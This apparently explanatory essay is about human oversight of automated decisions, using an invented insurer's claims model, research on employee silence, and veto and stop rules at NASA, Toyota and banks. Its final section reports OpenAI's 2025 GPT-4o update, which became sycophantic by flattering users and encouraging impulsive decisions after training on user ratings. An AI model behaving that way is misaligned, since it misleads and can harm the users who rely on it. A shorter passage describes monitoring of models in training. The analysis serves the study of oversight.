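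With these costs, an override that pays a claim the model denied does more good than harm, on average, if it has better than a one in six chance of being right. An override that denies a claim the model would have paid needs better than a five in six chance. So the insurer should let reviewers approve claims alone but require a second person before they deny one. NaviHealth's rule, as UnitedHealth described it to the court, has the same structure. But a rule that lets staff approve care freely helps much less if approvals count against them on a length-of-stay target.

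Reviewers don't always correct a model's unfairness, either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people saw a risk score before making a decision. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The insurer should check the accuracy of overrides separately for each customer group, since overrides could be accurate on average even if reviewers treat one group worse than the model does.

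Managers sometimes set a target for how often reviewers override the model. A maximum is meant to stop reviewers from second-guessing a good model, and a minimum is meant to prove that they aren't rubber-stamping it. Either target destroys the information that overrides would otherwise provide. In the table below, reviewers notice 40% of the errors in 10,000 decisions and, for simplicity, never overrule a correct decision except to fill a quota.

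| Model's true error rate | Overrides with no target | With a ceiling of 1% | With a minimum of 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 80 | 80 | 400 |
| 5% | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 400 |

Without a target, the insurer could tell from a rise in overrides from 200 to 400 that the model had become much worse, but either target would keep the number the same. The minimum also directly makes decisions worse when the model is good, because reviewers who have found only 80 real errors must reverse 320 correct decisions to reach 400.

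It is better to set a standard for how often overrides are right, and to have auditors measure this by re-deciding a random sample of claims without knowing which ones a reviewer changed. The sample should include claims where the reviewer agreed with the model. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling one obvious error a month and accepting everything else.

### What EU law requires

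The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between the firm that provides it and the firm that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

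These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

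The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention handling private insurance claims. If the invented insurer were in Europe, the Act might require human oversight of its pricing model but not of its claims model. The list does cover systems that decide, on a government's behalf, who is entitled to publicly funded health care.

Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires a firm to test its reviewers with planted errors. A deployer could train its reviewers and give them a button for reversing outputs without finding out whether they notice errors. The "authority" requirement in Article 26 may prove stricter. If a firm gives reviewers the power to reverse an output and then disciplines them for using it, a regulator would have good grounds to argue that they never had that authority.

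## Getting people to say what they have noticed

A reviewer who notices a wrong denial still has to decide whether to mention it. At the invented insurer, reviewers notice 200 errors a month and keep quiet about half of them. Research on employee silence gives two main explanations: people fear what will happen if they speak, or they think speaking is useless.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who also had full-time jobs. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about something they thought important. When asked why, 30% mentioned a fear of negative labels such as "troublemaker", 27.5% a fear of damaging relationships, 25% the futility of speaking up, and 22.5% a fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but it suggests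 that a rule against retaliation would miss much of what people are afraid of, because it can't stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer.

We can write the decision as a simple inequality. Someone speaks up if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that speaking changes something, b is how much the person values the change, and c is the expected cost of speaking. Suppose a reviewer values correcting an error at 10 points, sees a 25% chance of success and expects an objection to cost 4 points. The reviewer stays silent, because 2.5 is less than 4. Halving the cost or doubling the chance of success would be enough to change that. But if the reviewer thinks the chance is zero, making it safer to speak won't help at all, and if the cost is 12 points, even certain success won't be enough.

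So a firm has to know whether people stay silent because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is futile. Managers and colleagues can reduce the fear by changing how they treat people who object, and managers can reduce the sense of futility by fixing errors and letting everyone know that they did. The inequality leaves out emotion, though, and Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people tend to overestimate the danger.

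A meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) supports treating the two problems separately. They found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites, since the same person can raise some concerns and withhold others. Psychological safety was more closely related to silence, while people's belief that they could have an impact was more closely related to speaking up. A firm that only makes people feel safe may therefore hear fewer concerns than it hoped.

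### How a whole firm goes quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why silence spreads through entire organizations. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 article, they trace it to managers' fear of negative feedback and to beliefs that managers rarely state, such as that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. A manager with these beliefs is likely to conclude that an employee who objects to a planned change feels threatened by it or doesn't understand it.

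Employees then work out together what is safe to say, often from poor evidence. If someone criticizes a policy and later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason, even if it was not. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more likely in firms that compete on low costs and in highly competitive markets where resources are shrinking, because managers who focus on control find dissent more threatening. If this theoretical prediction is right, competition can discourage people from objecting as well as shorten the time for review.

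People may never have tested some of the beliefs that keep them quiet. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews at a large corporation and three further studies to identify five beliefs that employees take for granted about speaking up: that it harms your career, that you shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, that you shouldn't go over the boss's head, that you need solid data or a solution first, and that the boss will take criticism of a procedure personally. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a trade site's summary, quotes them as saying that people may hold back from "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than strong fear. Even a new manager who has never punished anyone can therefore inherit a team that doesn't speak up.

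The belief that speaking is useless can be wrong too. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites research by Romney and colleagues on 555 suggestions and concerns that employees raised over four years. The organization acted on 71.1% of them on average, and on 83.1% of those it treated as urgent. It had a formal process for tracking them, so its figures are probably better than most. An employer with figures like these should publish them. At the invented insurer, only 25 of 100 sound objections change anything, so reviewers who think objecting is mostly useless are right, and publishing that figure would only confirm their belief.

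### The hospital units that reported more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in hospitals, expecting better teams to make fewer of them. She compared eight units and found that those with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates.

She came to think that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about errors. Investigators visited the units at least daily, asked staff about problems and read patients' records, so the count depended partly on what people told them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then interviewed and observed staff and found large differences in how openly they discussed mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes nurse managers in the open units who talked about their own mistakes. In a more punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like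 a two-year-old who had been bad."

With only eight units, the study can't rule out that some of the open units really did make more errors. But it shows why a low count isn't necessarily good news. Edmondson also stressed that the differences were between small groups within the same hospital. If the insurer has four teams of ten reviewers, an average of 50% for speaking up could mean 80% in one team and 40% in the other three, and a company-wide survey would hide this.

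Later research supports the link between psychological safety and openness. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, and found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and information sharing, which means that differences in one account for about a quarter of the differences in the other. Most of these studies were surveys, and people who like their team may rate it highly on both, so the effect of making a team safer could be smaller than the correlation suggests.

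### What makes AI outputs harder to dispute

Someone who disputes an AI system's output often has only an impression, while the system's supporters have an accuracy figure. Suppose a manager at the insurer answers an objection by saying that the model is right 95% of the time. That figure is the average over all 10,000 claims. If reviewers raise 100 sound objections and 95 mistaken ones, the model is right on only about half of the disputed claims, and the manager should use that figure to judge the objection.

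The belief that you need solid data before you speak is especially harmful here, because the errors are statistical. Suppose a reviewer handles eight physical therapy claims in a month and thinks the model got three of them wrong. If the model's error rate for these claims were the usual 5%, the chance of three or more errors would be only 0.6%. But if each of the 40 reviewers sees eight claims of each of 20 kinds, there are 800 such groups, and about five of them will have three or more errors by chance every month.

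The reviewer can't settle this alone, but the firm can by rechecking more claims. Rechecking 30 more physical therapy claims would take about 45 hours at 90 minutes each. If the original run was bad luck, the firm should find one or two errors, and if the model gets three in eight wrong, it should find about 11. So a firm should ask reviewers only for the claim numbers and a reason for concern, and do the statistics itself. Admitting uncertainty may be hard enough already, and Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) covers a survey with that finding.

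Managers may also have built their strategy around the system. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Under such a policy, an employee who says an output is wrong risks looking like someone who hasn't adapted. Managers can also easily dismiss the objection as fear of being replaced, which the employee may have reason to feel.

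Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether requiring people to use AI makes them less likely to object to its outputs, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) summarizes two surveys of employees' awareness of AI, roughly how conscious they are that it may affect their careers. Among 203 service employees, those with greater awareness offered fewer suggestions and warnings, which the researchers linked to job insecurity. Among 319 hotel employees in China, those with greater awareness spoke up more if they had their managers' support and wanted to learn. The way managers introduce AI may therefore matter more than how much of it there is.

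Concern about appearances can also make people rely on AI too little. In a field experiment on an online labor marketplace, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers competing for contract extensions followed AI recommendations less when a human resources evaluator could see their choices. They feared that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment, and they performed worse as a result. These workers were under no pressure to show enthusiasm for AI, but where managers reward its use, the same concern could lead people to accept outputs they doubt.

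Employees at AI companies seem to keep quiet as well. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Movchan in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a safety, capability or accuracy concern to themselves in a meeting because speaking felt risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% of losing equity. An agency's survey is weak evidence, and 82% is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in ordinary firms two decades earlier. Equity may be a problem more specific to AI companies, since an employee whose shares depend on a successful launch has a personal reason not to delay it.

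### Which interventions work

Team training in hospitals has some of the strongest evidence, because researchers have compared deaths at hospitals with and without it. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a program that taught surgical teams at US veterans' hospitals to challenge one another and to hold briefings before operations. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% at the 34 without it, but the study did not assign hospitals to training at random. Nielsen and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 15 hospitals to train their maternity staff in teamwork or not, and found no significant effect on harm to mothers and babies across about 28,500 deliveries.

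The hospital programs borrowed heavily from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and question one another. United Airlines began an early program in 1981, three years after one of its planes ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. His crew knew fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of such training and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators. The researchers could not establish whether it prevented accidents, which are too rare to show an effect easily.

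Both kinds of training usually rely on a script. A nurse might first state a concern, then repeat it more firmly, then call a halt. The insurer could copy this by agreeing on a phrase such as "I want a second look at this," which every manager must answer by opening the file. A standard phrase makes an objection feel less personal, and it takes little effort to try.

Leaders can also ask for objections before they give their own opinion. In a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) found that staff, especially those of low status, felt safer speaking up where leaders invited and appreciated their contributions. But asking may not be enough. In a field experiment, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) had some leaders ask their teams for feedback and others share criticism they had received. A year later, only sharing criticism still had an effect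 on psychological safety. A claims manager could begin a monthly meeting by describing an objection that he or she had wrongly rejected.

An appointed devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of personal opinion. In laboratory studies, this often leads to better decisions than following an expert's recommendation, but Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that someone who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. A devil's advocate also can't report an error that only a silent reviewer has seen. The role is probably more useful for questioning a launch plan than for finding out what is going wrong with claims.

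Anonymous channels remove some fear, but they work poorly in small groups. If only three reviewers handle claims for intravenous antibiotics, managers can probably guess who sent an anonymous complaint about those claims. Managers also can't ask the sender for details. By contrast, analysts at NASA's reporting system for American aviation know who sent a report and can phone that person, then remove identifying details before they share it.

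Stubben and Welch (2020) studied about 2 million reports to hotlines and similar systems at American companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, but the result is still evidence against the idea that many reports mean a bad company.

| Intervention | Best evidence | What it mainly helps with |
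| --- | --- | --- |
| Team training in hospitals | Fewer deaths in one large comparison; no effect in a randomized trial | Fear |
| Crew resource management | Many studies of behavior, little on accidents | Fear |
| Leaders who invite and share criticism | A field experiment and surveys | Fear |
| Appointed devil's advocates | Laboratory experiments | Raising doubts that nobody wants to own |
| Anonymous channels | Correlations | Fear of being identified |

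None of these measures mainly addresses the feeling that speaking up is futile, and an anonymous channel could make it worse if senders never hear what happened. The insurer should answer every objection within a fixed time, explain its decision, and tell the whole team when an objection leads to a change. Morrison, See and Pan found that feeling powerless is a root cause of silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014). Letting good reviewers correct some claims themselves would therefore help, because it would give them power that encouragement can't.

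### Letting AI speak for the dissenter

Software could voice disagreement for people who are afraid to do it themselves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, dividing 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior" and made two decisions by online chat, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions led the seniors to favor a safe choice and the junior a bolder one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

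Every group made one decision without AI and one with a language model taking part. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it would reword and post as its own opinion. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be passing on the junior's views.

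The private channel made the juniors feel more marginalized and less psychologically safe. They rated their psychological safety 3.17 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI. They typed about 23% more text, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' interviews suggest why the private channel failed. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who had hoped the AI would give an opinion more weight felt intimidated when it didn't.

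Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the AI argued only for itself than when they had the private channel (an average of 5.08 compared with 3.25), and some felt less conspicuous when the AI disagreed too. But their higher satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean they had more influence, since about 80% of the final decisions across the experiment still matched what the seniors wanted.

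Only 12 juniors used each version, in 20-minute chats with strangers, so the results may not carry over to a team that works together for years. Still, they are a warning against the obvious product, a private channel that hides who disagreed. Hiding the person's identity reduced one risk of speaking, but it also removed the reason to listen, because the group could not tell that a colleague with relevant knowledge thought it was wrong. At the insurer, a message such as "a reviewer with ten years' experience of these claims disagrees" might hide the reviewer's name and still give the group some reason to listen.

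People may be more willing to tell software what is wrong than to tell a manager. The News International reports that a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found employees more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager than with a human one, partly because it seemed less political. They were not more willing to raise emotional concerns. Tamme and Levin expect AI to be good at collecting and sorting suggestions but worse at making people feel heard. They have proposed a randomized trial with about 2,000 consultants at one firm, comparing a weekly conversation with an AI agent, a human coach with surveys, and no organized channel. The trial would count the suggestions the firm carries out, which is a better test than counting those it collects.

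### When complaints become cheap to write

AI also helps employees write objections. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time for a writing task by 40% and raised its quality by 18%. With that help, a reviewer who needs half an hour to write up a disputed claim, or who isn't confident in written English, might object instead of letting the claim go.

British employment tribunals, which hear workers' legal claims against employers, show what may follow. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026. The tribunals' presidents said AI was probably making claims more complex. The tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll, and most offices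 now get about 20 a month. One employment lawyer replied that the delays began long before generative AI, that the tribunals have been short of resources for years, and that AI can help workers who can't afford a lawyer.

In *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026), nearly three-quarters of European business leaders also report more AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. But in Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*, only 33% of British employers that had seen more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination named AI-assisted complaints as one of the causes. Most of these disputes are about how employers treat workers rather than the outputs of AI systems, but workers can use the same writing tools to raise concerns about either.

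At the insurer, making objections easier to write could raise the number of sound ones from 100 a month to 180, and the number of mistaken ones from 95 to 285. The share of objections that are sound would fall from 51% to 39%. If managers have 65 hours a month to consider objections, the time available for each would fall from 20 minutes to about eight. The insurer currently corrects 25 of the 100 errors that reviewers dispute. At the same rate it would correct 45 of 180, but if hurried managers acted on fewer than 14% of the sound objections, it would correct fewer errors than it does now.

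A complaint polished with AI may also persuade people less. The News International describes research by Cardon and Coman with 1,100 participants, who doubted the sincerity of a message's author when AI had given a medium or high level of help. Managers can no longer assume that a polished complaint took half an hour to write and that its author must therefore be serious.

Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026) advises employers to judge a complaint by its substance and, if it is long or unclear, to meet the employee early and ask what the problem is. For claims, the insurer could replace the free-text form with three short fields: the claim number, the fact or rule that the model got wrong, and where to find it in the file. A manager can check these in a few minutes, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and short fields leave little room for padding.

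### Reading the number of reports

Suppose the insurer receives 60 correct reports in a month when the model makes 500 errors. After an update, it receives 30 in a month when the model makes 200. A manager who sees only the reports may think that staff have become half as willing to speak. But the reporting rate has gone up:

60 / 500 = 12%
30 / 200 = 15%

The insurer has to estimate the number of errors, which makes the comparison less certain. If auditors recheck 1,000 random claims and find 50 errors, the total for all 10,000 is probably between 365 and 635, which puts the reporting rate between about 9% and 16%. If they find 20 after the update, the rate is between about 10% and 27%. The insurer can't be sure that the reporting rate has risen, but it has no good reason to think the rate has halved.

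The reporting rate also combines two things, noticing errors and being willing to report them. If reviewers noticed 40% of the errors before the update, they reported 60 of the 200 they noticed, or 30%. Errors are harder to spot when they are rare, so suppose reviewers noticed only 25% afterward. They would then have reported 30 of 50, or 60%, so their willingness to speak would have doubled while their ability to spot errors got worse. To separate the two, the insurer could add an "I disagree" box to each claim and show the answers only to the auditors. Reviewers who tick it but don't file an objection have noticed something without reporting it.

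Surveys can help explain why people don't say what they have noticed. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed a questionnaire with three items on whether leaders make it safe to speak up and dissent about AI outputs. They tested the part containing those items on 202 leaders. A firm that uses such questions should also put them to reviewers, since managers are poorly placed to judge how safe others feel speaking up to them.

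After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up an expert panel under a new law to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, held more than 250 interviews, and published its review in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Employees were confused by the number of channels for reporting problems, and some doubted that the main one, Speak Up, would keep them anonymous. Many preferred to tell their own manager.

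Telling a manager can be the quickest way to get something fixed, but the result depends on how that manager reacts, and a spoken warning may never appear in the company's figures. The panel also found that employees who did safety work on the regulator's behalf could still face retaliation through their pay or their place on a furlough list, even after Boeing reorganized the unit to protect them. Employees therefore had good reason to ask who would learn that they had used a reporting channel, as well as whether one existed.

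In January 2024, shortly before the review came out, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing jet in flight. The company later said that Speak Up submissions in early 2024 were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. Employees may have begun to trust the channel, or the accident may have alarmed them enough to use it anyway. To tell which, Boeing would need to know how many faults employees were seeing and how many they still weren't reporting.

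## Deciding who can stop a release or a running system

The invented insurer's supplier has finished a new version of the claims model. The insurer wants to install it on Monday because a rival is still winning customers with its two-day settlements. A reviewer who tried the new version thinks it gets too many physical therapy claims wrong, and has told the claims director. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who has the power to stop it.

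Many firms may not have decided who can stop a release or a running system. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed 28 people who design, build or manage AI systems. Respondents described 12 projects that their organizations had dropped and five that went ahead but that they thought should have been dropped. Most reported no set procedure for deciding whether to drop a project. In one of the five, the respondent warned that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted AI anyway.

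Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of those 17 projects, while development problems such as poor performance affected 14 and shortages of money, time or skills affected nine. The survey is too small to show how common these factors are, but it suggests that a reviewer who raises a fault before launch may get further by presenting it as poor performance or a future expense.

### Decisions to make in advance

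If the reviewer can only advise, the claims director can launch despite the reviewer's objections. A veto would keep the old version running. But reviewers with a veto may use it too often, because people blame them for a bad launch and rarely credit them with a good one. As a compromise, the insurer could let the director overrule the reviewer, but only in a signed note that goes to the board.

Who the reviewer reports to matters almost as much. If the reviewer reports to the claims director, the person who wants to launch also decides the reviewer's pay. The insurer could have the reviewer report to the chief risk officer instead.

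If a claims department pays for the review out of its own budget, it can order a shorter one when money is tight, without telling reviewers to be lenient. The board could set aside the money each year so that the department can't spend it on anything else.

The insurer then has to decide how much evidence is enough and who must provide it. Suppose it tests the new version on 30 physical therapy claims. The usual error rate is 5%, but the new version's true error rate on such claims is 15%. If the reviewer has to prove that the rate is above 5%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the test must find at least five errors. Even though the reviewer is right, the test will find that many only 48% of the time.

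Suppose instead that the launch team has to prove, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. A single error in 30 claims would fail the test, and a normal version with a 5% error rate would fail 79% of the time. With so few claims, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose, so the insurer should test more claims and assign the burden before it sees any results.

Reviewers may disagree. Suppose three reviewers each independently object to 60% of bad releases and 10% of good ones, and that 10 of every 100 releases are bad.

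| Objections needed to stop a release | Bad releases stopped, of 10 | Good releases delayed, of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9.4 | 24.4 |
| Two | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Three | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The release threshold also applies to decisions made by a committee. If a bad release costs $50 million and a delay costs $2 million, one objection should be enough to stop a release. Compared with requiring two objections, this rule prevents about $144 million in losses over 100 releases and adds about $50 million in delay costs. If a rival's launch raises the cost of a delay to $10 million, the extra delays cost about $250 million, and the insurer would do better to require two objections.

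Developers also need a default for when time runs out. In August 2026 OpenAI set a cautious one for certain models in training and testing. Software monitors the models and alerts staff to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

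The last decision is who may approve a restart. Each day of a stoppage costs money, so pressure to restart grows, and a manager who can restart the system alone can undo the stop immediately. Whoever stops the system should write down what has to change, and someone other than the launch manager should confirm that it has. OpenAI paused a large training run that summer and restarted it on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes many of the new safeguards but not who approved the restart.

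An organization can also reintroduce a stopped system in another form, or stop it in only one place. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count of abandoned systems for these reasons. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have worked on these questions for longer than most firms. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7) that made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for managing models. According to the guidance, people are more willing to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture support them.

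Three regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made. Developers first state the model's purpose and test it. Validators then examine its assumptions and data and compare its outputs with actual outcomes, normally before the bank uses it. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if results fall outside the limits the bank has set.

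The new guidance gives challengers less to rely on if managers resist. It says regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. A bank with "an urgent business need" may use a model before validation is complete if it considers extra controls, and a manager could easily argue that a competitor's launch creates such a need. The guidance also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on where the validators sit in the organization. That is reasonable, but rigor is harder to maintain when the validators' boss wants a quick approval.

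The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or AI agents, though it tells banks to use their own judgment about controls for those. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so a bank that used the kind of income averaging behind Australia's Robodebt scheme could conclude that the guidance didn't apply.

There is little evidence on whether effective challenge reduces errors, and one well-known failure happened soon after the 2011 guidance. In January 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan Chase was exceeding its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The office wanted to adopt a new model that roughly halved the estimate, and the bank's model reviewers approved it by the end of the month. The office went on to lose about $6 billion on its trades that year.

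JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found that the reviewers had been under pressure to hurry, which may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. The model was only one cause of the losses, but the reviewers gave in to deadline pressure even though they were competent, separate from the traders and able to refuse approval.

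### NASA after the loss of Columbia

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing that foam had struck during liftoff, and managers refused. The board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe. Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch in 1986 had been in the same position. The board also found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their resources.

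The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA created one in 2005 and reorganized it the following year into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. People in these roles often work alongside a project, but they report through their own chain of command and the project doesn't fund them.

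Under NASA's dissent procedure, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, put their disagreement on record but support the decision, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their separate positions and what each recommends. They present this together to the next level of management, and the dispute can go up to the NASA administrator. When a decision leaves a risk to people's lives, the technical authority has to agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager has to accept it, and the people who will face it have to consent.

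The arrangement soon came under strain. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off a part of the fuel tank that NASA hadn't yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would put schedule pressure on later flights. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the station, and Discovery flew safely in July.

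So NASA's technical experts could make sure that the head of the agency heard their objection, decided personally and had to defend the decision in public, but they did not have an absolute veto. In 2024 the agency made the more cautious choice with Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had failed on the way to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring its two astronauts home, but NASA wasn't confident about how the thrusters would behave and brought it back empty. Starliner and Discovery both landed safely, which doesn't prove that NASA was too cautious in 2024 or that Griffin was right.

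After losing two shuttles in 113 flights, NASA lost none in the 22 flights between Columbia and the end of the program in 2011. At the old rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about 67%, so the record can't show that the new arrangements helped. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit.

### Stopping the production line

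Toyota gives ordinary assembly workers the power to stop production. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord above the line, a light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving while they try to fix it, and stops only if the car reaches the end of that section before they succeed. Once they have dealt with the problem, the leader pulls the cord again to cancel the alert.

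A 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that a worker typically pulled the cord for help nearly a dozen times a shift and that only about one of those pulls stopped the line. A worker doesn't have to be certain that something is wrong, because a mistaken pull usually takes only a minute of the team leader's time.

The best evidence that this works outside Japan comes from Fremont, California, where in 1982 General Motors closed a plant with a terrible reputation. It reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers, who were now given the cord to stop the line. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, the same as at Toyota's plant in Takaoka, Japan, and about a third as many as at a GM plant in Massachusetts. But the new managers had also introduced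 teamwork, new training and a promise to avoid layoffs, so the low defect rate can't be credited to the cord alone.

General Motors had trouble repeating this success. In 2010 the radio program This American Life reported that workers at some GM factories were yelled at for pulling the cord that stops the line. A right to stop the line has little effect if managers are judged only on how many cars the factory makes.

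The insurer could copy Toyota by limiting each stop to a small share of its claims. Suppose it handles 320 physical therapy claims a month, or about 15 each working day. If a reviewer switched the model off for those claims alone, staff would have to settle them by hand, at 90 minutes each instead of 36. That would add about 14 hours of work a day, or 5% of the review staff's time. This is little enough that the insurer could let any reviewer, even a junior one, do it on suspicion and have a senior colleague look into it within a day. Switching the model off for all 10,000 claims would soon create a backlog, so it should require stronger evidence and be decided by someone more senior.

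### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, for example about users' mental health.

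*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks the company ran before the launch. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. Safety tests focused on dangerous requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off.

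OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update had good results, and the company chose to launch it despite a few people's unfavorable impressions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

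The test results understandably carried more weight. A manager can present a favorable user test and compare it with last month's, whereas "it feels off" doesn't indicate how large the problem is. Holding the update would also have meant giving up a visible benefit to avoid an unmeasured harm.

But the test results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also relied partly on similar ratings, so if users enjoy flattery, a model that had learned to flatter them would do well on the test.

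An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault in their behavior, and that expert testers say something feels off about 60% of the faulty ones and 15% of the good ones. After such a complaint, the chance that an update is faulty is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

Suppose the update also passes a user test that 90% of good updates pass. If only 20% of faulty updates would pass it, the chance of a fault falls to about 9%. If users like the faulty ones just as much, 90% of those would pass too, and the chance stays at 31%. A firm that will accept a 20% risk should launch in the first case and wait in the second. So before managers use a good result to dismiss a doubt, they should ask whether the test could have detected the suspected fault.

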